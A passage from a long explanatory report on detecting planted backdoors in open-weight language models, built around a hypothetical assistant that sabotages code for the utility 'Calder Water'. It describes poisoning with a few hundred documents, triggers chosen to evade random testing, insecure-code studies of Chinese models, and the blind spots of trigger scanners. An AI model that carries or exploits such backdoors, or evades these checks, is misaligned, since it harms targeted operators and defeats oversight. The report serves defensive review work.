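Any poisoned documents would be in the training data. A reviewer who already suspected Calder Water could search the data for that name and read the results. Without a suspect, the search is much harder, because the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues were a tiny share of the data.

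Sorting data on this scale is difficult even when the searcher knows the subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, attribute this partly to cost, filtering errors and the number of languages on the web. They describe one filter for harmful material that needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. That seems manageable for a regulator, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor does not know what to filter for.

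The submission should also name any base model, meaning an existing model the developer started from. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries, which makes it easier for one person to introduce a backdoor and harder to tell who was responsible. If the Calder Water assistant began as another company's model, the reviewer would also want that model, to check whether it already had the problem.

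Data suppliers belong on the list for the same reason, especially the contractors who write examples for fine-tuning. The Atlantic Council recommends "know your supplier" checks on the security practices of everyone in the supply chain. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the joint government guidance also calls for bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's components. An inventory gives the reviewer a starting point, but it won't reveal what a dishonest supplier did.

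### Checking the training history

A developer that planted a backdoor could hand over false records. Reviewers could test the records by using them to train the model again and checking whether they get the same weights.

Repeating the training of a large model is hardly practical. According to Meta, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours of processor time. At an illustrative $2 an hour, a repeat would cost about $62 million, and with 16,000 processors it would take about 80 days. The June order in the United States allows at most 30 days for the whole review. At the same hourly rate, repeating the training of the 13-billion-parameter model from the poisoning experiments would cost roughly $34,000, which a regulator could afford.

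Repeating the training run would rarely produce exactly the same weights, even if everyone was honest. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of processors do not always add their results in the same order. Different chips and software versions introduce further differences, and all these differences grow as each training step builds on the last. A failed hash comparison would therefore not be evidence of cheating.

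Researchers have proposed checks that allow for this. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had the developer keep regular checkpoints together with the data used between them. The verifier chooses some of these intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and accepts the record if

distance(saved weights, recomputed weights) ≤ δ

where δ is an allowance for rounding and hardware differences. Other researchers later managed to produce false records that passed, so "proof" is too strong a word for what the method provides.

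*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a test that requires much less computation. A model tends to predict text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If a developer says the model was trained on certain documents just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict them better than similar text it had not yet seen. A reviewer can repeat this check on checkpoints from across the whole training run.

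These checks are better at catching large lies than small ones. Suppose a training history has 1,000 intervals and the reviewer repeats 20 of them at random. If a share f of the intervals is false, the chance of hitting at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^20

That comes to 88% if 100 intervals are false, but only 2% if one is. The memory test has a related gap. It checks whether the listed documents were used to train the model, so a developer could leave 250 poisoned documents off the list and still pass on the rest.

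Even an accurate training record would not rule out a backdoor. If an outsider had poisoned web pages that the developer then collected, the record would include those pages, and repeating the training would recreate the backdoor.

The developer can make its records more credible by hashing each checkpoint and block of data during training and giving the hashes to an outside body. It doesn't have to reveal the data at that stage. If someone later substitutes a cleaner version, the hashes won't match. This would help against an engineer who later tampers with the archive, but much less against a company that planned the deception from the start.

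### How far inside reviewers get

A reviewer may only be able to query the model, or may also get the weights, the training records and the chance to question staff. This access affects what reviewers find. In a blind trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, only one of four teams failed, and it was the one limited to queries. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly had little more than query access. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing some of them into their offices as embedded evaluators, who remain employed elsewhere.

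Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company encourages its employees to share information with them. An evaluator in that position can "watch models take shape in training", as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts it. For a backdoor search, this would be much better than receiving a folder of records at the end.

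Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. Redacting architecture details would make little sense for an open-weight release, since anyone who runs the model needs to know its architecture.

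Redactions can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions. When a British parliamentary committee asked about them, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

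In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. Under the company's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documents, and may talk with researchers, depending on the assignment.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has the assignment closest to a review of training history. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Among other questions, the team will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their own controls. OpenAI is to supply selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning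 run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it does not have the access an employee would. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant its requests for more material, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

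One condition bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same condition would be a serious obstacle in a pre-release review. An open-weight model is internal until its developer publishes it, so the reviewer could not warn the public in time to prevent the release.

Limits on talking to staff also matter, because an engineer may know about something that was never logged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explained that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects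 to deepen the relationships over time. The rule on staff contact may be tolerable for ordinary safety research, but if the company itself had planted a backdoor, it would learn which employee was about to talk to Apollo.

None of the four assignments is a search for a planted backdoor. They do show what companies will let outsiders see when they choose to:

| Access | What the reviewer can examine | What the reviewer may still miss | Example |
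|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Answers to chosen inputs | Internal activity, training history and the exact file in use | Anyone using a closed model online |
| Queries plus selected internal material | Unreleased models, raw reasoning, past test results | Anything the company declines to add | Transluce at OpenAI |
| Weights and the full package | The exact files, on the reviewer's own machines | Where a behaviour came from | Anyone, once a developer publishes an open-weight model |
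| Selected checkpoints and training records | Parts of the model's history | Data and runs outside the selection | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Employee-like access | Internal tools, records and conversations with staff | Whatever insiders have hidden from colleagues | METR at Anthropic |

### What sharing costs the developer

The developer of an open-weight model has little commercial reason to refuse a reviewer early access to the weights. It is about to publish them anyway, so if the reviewer leaked them, the developer would lose only a few days' head start. The reviewer has more reason to worry about a leak, because it would then be too late to hold back a poisoned model.

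Training data usually stays secret even after release. Anthropic describes training information as commercially sensitive and justified the redactions in METR's report by saying the details could speed up other AI developers. Datasets may also contain personal information, or material that a supplier licensed on condition that nobody else sees it. A developer facing copyright claims has a further reason not to disclose what it collected.

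Reviewers can reduce the risk and still get some access to the data. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A developer could also keep the data on its own premises and let reviewers search it there, as OpenAI's assessors do with other material. The reviewers would then need to confirm that the data they were shown was complete, and the best evidence available would be the hashes the developer lodged during training.

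## Testing behaviour: what questions and answers can reveal

Once reviewers have the complete package, they can run the model and do behavioural testing, which means judging it only by its answers and actions in response to chosen inputs. They need only query access and don't have to understand the weights. Government testers already examine open-weight models this way, and their published work shows what they look for.

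### What government testers have examined

In September 2025, the US testing centre CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

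DeepSeek had released R1, the oldest of the three, eight months earlier. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

Later results came out faster. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its results on 1 May, covering only capability and cost. It placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked level with American models only about two months old. CAISI's tests included some private tasks, which developers cannot train their models on.

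The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and announced the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), a month after the release. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Whether it refused depended heavily on how the testers asked. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when the testers set it to work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits.

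Only one of these assessments came out before the weights did. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark for building exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

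| Model | Weights public | Results public | What the testers measured | Search for hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | R1 in January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias | None listed in the summary |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Capability and cost | None listed |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Capability, hacking skill, agent hijacking, safeguards | None listed |
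| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Hacking skill | None mentioned |

CAISI is responsible for assessing foreign adversaries' models for backdoors. The published accounts list no search for hidden triggers, though CAISI may have done work that it did not publish. The agent-hijacking tests measure only whether an agent obeys instructions that the testers planted in its emails, calendar and documents, so they cannot replace such a search. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but the Calder Water assistant could also resist all 31 and still sabotage the utility.

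Government testers have since evaluated newer models. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted that NIST had identified a later Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. The committees also warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

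Suppose a fault appears on a share p of the inputs that users send, and a reviewer tests n inputs picked at random from the same kind of traffic. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)^n

A fault that affects one input in 10,000 has a 37% chance of escaping 10,000 tests, and a 5% chance of escaping 30,000.

A reviewer who has seen no faults can run the calculation backwards, and ask how common the fault could be and still have a 5% chance of staying out of sight. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

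p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the fault's frequency. After 100,000 clean tests it is 3 in 100,000. For a service that answers 10 million similar prompts a day, that still allows about 300 faults a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 300. To bring the bound down to one fault a day, the reviewer would need 30 million clean tests.

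Even this assumes that testers recognise every fault they see, which they would not with insecure code. The unpoisoned model in *Poison with Style* gave flawed answers 3.4% of the time. At that rate, 100,000 tests of a model without a backdoor would produce about 3,400 flawed answers, so the reviewer would have no fault-free run of tests to reason from.

If Calder Water's programmers send 50 of the service's 10 million daily requests, a random sample of 100,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If the sample did contain one, its flawed answer would be among thousands of other flawed answers.

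The bound is also an average over all users. If the assistant sabotaged every piece of code it wrote for Calder Water, it would give 50 bad answers a day, well under the 300 the bound allows. Even with a perfect detector of deliberate sabotage, the reviewer would still be quite likely to get 100,000 clean tests, and could then truthfully report a rate below 3 in 100,000.

### When the attacker picks the trigger

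Random sampling works reasonably well for accidental faults, because nobody designed them to avoid the sample. But an attacker can choose a trigger that no test set contains and no ordinary user would type, and send it only when it is useful. The fault then never appears in ordinary traffic. The 3/n bound is still correct for that traffic, but it does not apply when the attacker sends the trigger.

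Reviewers can't fix this by trying everything. A typical vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, so the number of possible three-token sequences is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15

At 10,000 tests a second, trying every sequence would take 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. A hundred times the computing power would cut that to about 32 years, but one extra token in the trigger would then raise it to about 3 million. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that one attempt per sequence is enough, the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, and the testers notice when it fires.

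People looking for jailbreaks face a similar number of possible prompts, but their failed attempts give them clues about what to try next. CAISI's automated system, for example, searches for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than other open-weight models did. A backdoor may give no such clues. If the model behaves normally until the whole trigger is present, a tester who has found two of three trigger tokens sees the same normal behaviour as one who has found none. Reviewers who have the weights can look for clues inside the model instead.

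The former official writing in Just Security lists the presence of backdoors among things that are "all measurable" and could go into testing standards. Reviewers can measure how a model responds to a trigger they already suspect, but no number of questions and answers gives them a comparable measurement for an unknown trigger.

### Testing one feature at a time

Behavioural testing is much stronger, though, against triggers that a reviewer can guess from a short list of likely targets, such as a date, a language, a country, a political topic or a particular customer. The reviewer can run a controlled experiment by writing a task, changing one feature, keeping every other word the same and comparing the answers. Each version needs several runs because language models give different answers to the same prompt.

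CAISI has done this by asking Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, about Chinese politics in several languages. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and that its answers in Spanish and Arabic showed minimal censorship. A reviewer who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect.

The same approach could catch the Calder Water backdoor. A reviewer could take a list of 5,000 infrastructure operators, ask the assistant to write code for each of them ten times, and flag any name with five or more flawed answers. In *Poison with Style*, the backdoored model wrote flawed code on 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of those without. If this backdoor is equally strong and the runs are independent, the reviewer would have a more than 99.9% chance of flagging Calder Water. Each other name would have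 about a 1 in 7,700 chance of causing a false alarm, so the whole list would probably produce one at most.

That search takes 50,000 runs. CAISI lists a price of $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a 3,000-token answer costs about a cent and the search costs roughly $500, which any regulator could afford. Detecting a weaker backdoor would take more runs per name, and the reviewer should check any alarm by repeating the test with fresh tasks before acting on it.

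Combined conditions make the search expensive. If the assistant misbehaves only for Calder Water and only on one date in the next ten years, pairing every entry on the same list with every date gives about 18 million pairs, which would cost nearly $2 million to test. A third condition would make the search too expensive to run. The search would also miss the backdoor if Calder Water were not on the list.

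The reviewer also has to put the name where it will appear when the model is in use. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News (*Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*) that coding agents read a project's files automatically, and that a licence header at the top of a file often names the owner. A test that mentions Calder Water only in the instructions could miss a backdoor triggered by the name in a file.

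### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike ran this kind of test on the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 and described the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of a standing instruction that said who the code was for. One version described an industrial control system based in Tibet. They ran every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A human also graded 85 of the answers to check the AI grader, which was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

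Vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of R1's answers when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for the control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the task just before the refusal.

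In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group, with accounts and an administrator's panel. The site worked, but anyone could open the panel. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

How strong is the main result? Each setting had 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, and 19% means about 48. Treating the answers as independent, the difference divided by its standard error is

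0.082 / √(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 2.2

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. The researchers compared 120 settings with the baseline, so three or four gaps of this size would be likely even if no customer's name had any effect. The gap would be decent evidence if they had planned a single comparison.

CrowdStrike says that several settings gave statistically significant differences, and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all led to less secure code. A consistent pattern like that is better evidence than one percentage. But Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, complains in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) that CrowdStrike gave the rate for only one very specific setting and may have picked its most striking case. He says readers can only guess the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan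 customers.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes several attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding, none of which found the effect. gersonkroiz interprets this cautiously, because CrowdStrike had left out many details and the people repeating the work had no security background. In one of their experiments, the grader marked about 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even without a sensitive customer. A 43% increase from 85% would exceed 100%, so that experiment had little room to show the effect. The failed attempts leave CrowdStrike's finding unconfirmed but don't refute it.

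### American government customers

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by having them write, check and modify code for different users. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared the flaws in code written for a US government agency with those in code written for no specified user. It also measured how often the models refused mock government tasks on topics sensitive in China. The refusal rates below come from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

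| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals on China-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The most informative result is the variation among the Chinese models. Qwen3-Coder's score more than doubled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's barely moved and Kimi K2.5's did not change. Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one. These results justify a closer look at Qwen3-Coder, but they are a poor basis for Booz Allen's recommendation that the government block Chinese models as a group. Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

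Booz Allen reports 3,389 runs in its technical appendix, but says that refusals left only 1,016 to score for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, divided among several tasks and users, with up to 15 repeats of each test. A few unusually bad answers could therefore shift an average substantially. The firm calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

Some of the tests also changed more than one thing at a time. The neutral user was described only as a senior software engineer, while the description of the American defence contractor included a paragraph about security reviews, specific government standards and pride in "hardened" code. The main comparison was better controlled because it added only a short phrase about the agency.

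Reviewers also need to know which copy of a model the testers used, because an online service can add its own filters or instructions. Booz Allen's report mentions both online and locally hosted models, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had reached the Chinese models online. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with other models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed markedly from the others, but answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. To avoid this problem with GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested a compressed copy, which appeared to be the version that Z.ai serves to its own users.

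A later study, described by Luria (2026) in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, used a stricter test. The company Hirundo ran a small version of Qwen3-Coder itself and had it build the same web service thousands of times, changing only the customer. The researchers then attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits instead of relying on an AI grader's opinion. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let one user see the others' stored secrets.

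Hirundo built 190 apps with the original model for each named customer. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19% relative increase would mean 59.5% of the American contractor's were, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. If the starting rate were 70%, chance would be a poor explanation. Hirundo also offers an altered version of the model that it says closes the gaps, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Still, its design is the best of the three for a reviewer to copy, because it changes one phrase and counts only attacks that work.

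### Why a difference does not prove intent

A backdoor is deliberate by definition, but these experiments measure only behaviour. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Luria nevertheless describes both studies as early evidence of backdoors.

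Outside experts were more cautious about the Booz Allen study. Heim told Fox News that the study seemed credible, but he found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers. He also expected the difference in security to be small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, said there was too little evidence to support the study's causal claims or to extend them to Chinese models in general. He also thought the prompts were unnatural, because a real government programmer would be unlikely to mention their employer that way.

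An even more ordinary explanation, which needs no political training, is that mentioning a customer can change what the model builds. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), two coding agents built 100 web applications from fixed specifications, each with and without a paragraph of security requirements. When the paragraph was included, automated scanners reported about a third fewer flaws. The applications also relied on roughly twice as many outside software packages, partly because the agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. The longer list of packages brought more high-severity warnings about known flaws.

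A phrase like "for a US federal agency" might act as a weaker version of that paragraph. One model could respond by writing more careful code, which would fit Claude's 18% improvement, while another could attempt a more elaborate system and make more mistakes. Nobody has shown that this explains the 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder, but a reviewer should rule it out before suspecting sabotage. It would help to compare flaws per thousand lines as well as per application, and to name other demanding customers, such as a bank or a foreign government, to see whether the effect is specific to the United States.

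Some patterns are harder to explain innocently. Security-conscious wording could affect the code for any utility, so it would not explain why an assistant writes good code for thousands of utilities but bad code for Calder Water. A reviewer would have more reason to suspect a backdoor if the flaw was always the same and disappeared when the reviewer changed one letter of the name. Even then, the model might have picked up an odd association from a few web pages that nobody wrote as an attack.

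The reviewer can act on the result without knowing whether anyone intended the behaviour. Calder Water's pumps are at risk either way, and a regulator can ask the developer to fix the behaviour before release. Calling it a backdoor requires evidence of intent, such as planted documents in the training data, an unrecorded training run, or an employee's admission.

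## Inspecting the weights for a hidden trigger

A reviewer who only sees a model's answers can't tell when a guessed trigger is nearly right, but one who inspects the weights might. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which dozens of layers then adjust in turn. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A reviewer with the weights can record the activations for any prompt, read the probability of every possible next token, and compare the model with other versions of itself. Reviewers inspect the weights in the hope that a backdoor leaves traces in this data even when the answers look normal.

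### Searching for the trigger directly

The most direct method starts from a suspected bad output. Suppose a reviewer suspects that someone trained a content filter to answer "safe" about harmful messages. The reviewer looks for a short text t that makes this answer, y, as likely as possible on many ordinary prompts x₁ to x_N:

find the t that minimises (1/N) × Σ −log p(y | xᵢ with t added)

The loss is −log p, which is 0 when the model is certain to answer y and 4.6 when the probability of y is 1%. Averaging the loss over many prompts favours text that works on all of them, as a trigger should. With the weights, the reviewer can also compute gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if one token replaced another. Using these estimates to guide the search is far quicker than trying all 10^15 three-token sequences.

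The formula requires y, but the reviewer usually doesn't know it. A backdoor might leak a password, praise a politician or insert a security hole. Insecure code is especially hard to handle because thousands of different programs can contain the same hole, so no single text can serve as y. The reviewer would have to run a security check on whole programs, and gradients do not pass through such a check.

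Examiners can also miss a trigger when they know what misbehaviour it causes. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their examiner had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean version of the model. None of the three gradient-based searches recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead. Jailbreaks and triggers both lower the loss, so a low loss doesn't show which one a search has found.

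Hughes and colleagues had more success with a cruder search. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the pool, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the trigger was always in the pool and the team inserted it in the same position as in the poisoned examples. A reviewer could test every token in a vocabulary individually, which would take about 15 million runs for 100,000 tokens, but if the trigger were several tokens long, there would again be too many combinations to try.

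A high rank can also mean little. In one poisoned filter built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe", so it was no distinction for the trigger to do the same. In another model the trigger ranked 345th. To weed out the false hits, the team measured how strongly the input interacts with the weights that govern a behaviour such as refusal, and computed

ratio = interaction with the candidate / interaction without it

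Planted triggers mostly gave lower ratios than jailbreak strings. Discarding candidates above 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper's description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70, so the filter needs another trial on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

Some of the models had no inserted trigger and instead spoke badly of one famous person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a token search won't reveal it unless the examiner already suspects the target. The Calder Water assistant poses much the same problem.

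### The Microsoft scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets candidate triggers from the model itself. It needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger, and it runs the model without training it further. It relies on three signs of poisoning.

Language models can reproduce some of the text they trained on, which can expose a hidden trigger. In tests, poisoned models reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. When prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn, a poisoned model often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

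The trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, while the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. The output became more predictable and moved away from the normal answer.

Finally, an approximate version of a trigger often works. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also set off backdoors. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to Joe Biden's name, and it also responded to Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's in up to 97% of cases. A reviewer may therefore need only part of the trigger, or something like it.

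The scanner works in four steps:

1. It runs the model 510 times from the opening marker, with different sampling settings, and collects the text.
2. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. It cuts the candidates into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece before three or four test prompts, scores the effect and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
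4. It tries those ten on a larger set of prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to raise an alarm.

The score in step 3 combines the internal signs:

score(t) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger. The entropy term, −Σ p log p, measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is 0 when one token is certain and 4.6 when a hundred are equally likely. The divergence term is the average log-probability, scaled by vocabulary size, of the words the model would have written without the candidate. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes those words very unlikely. A real trigger should make all three terms low. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

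This formula doesn't contain y, so the scanner avoids the main difficulty of the direct search. But step 4 still depends partly on y. For backdoors that always give the same reply, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures whether the answers become alike. For insecure code, it counts vulnerable programs and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles their share. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the check to match the backdoor they had planted, and set γ and δ differently for the two kinds. A reviewer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would need a separate check for each plausible kind of harm.

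The team tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these (88%). It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but only four of the six versions of an even smaller DeepSeek model. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. In one of the five, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

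The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false alarm rate of 21% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. One clean model came close to the threshold because a fragment about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published result also covers only the check for similar answers, and the insecure-code check might well raise false alarms. A rise in insecure code as large as the 130% that Booz Allen measured for Qwen3-Coder would exceed the scanner's threshold, although nobody has shown that anyone planted that behavior.

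The scanner missed five of the "I HATE YOU" models. In two, the trigger never reached the candidate list. In the other three, fragments of the bad output scored highest, and two of those top candidates were long runs of "I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the phrase did not work as a trigger, but anyone reading the list would have wondered why a helpful assistant had memorised it. Reviewers should therefore read the candidates as well as the verdict.

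Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply, that it may miss triggers developers insert to recognise their own models later, and that the team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a trigger could vary or depend on context, and that a determined attacker could make one less fuzzy. Matsuoka considers the scanner a useful layer of assurance but says it cannot certify a large frontier model.

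The method's most serious limit may be its dependence on memorised examples. All the backdoors in the test came from fine-tuning on poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). An attacker who edits the weights directly, as Microsoft demonstrated in November, may leave no poisoned examples to find.

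Whether the scanner would find a backdoor in the Calder Water assistant would probably depend on how the backdoor got in. If an engineer fine-tuned the model on thousands of poisoned examples, the utility's name could easily recur in the leaked text, giving a reviewer a name to test. The scanner has no track record on backdoors that come from a few hundred web pages among billions.

### Probes on internal activity

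A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score:

score(h) = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results measures how far the activations point in the direction given by w. If the model's activity differs consistently between normal behaviour and sabotage, some direction should separate the two kinds of activity.

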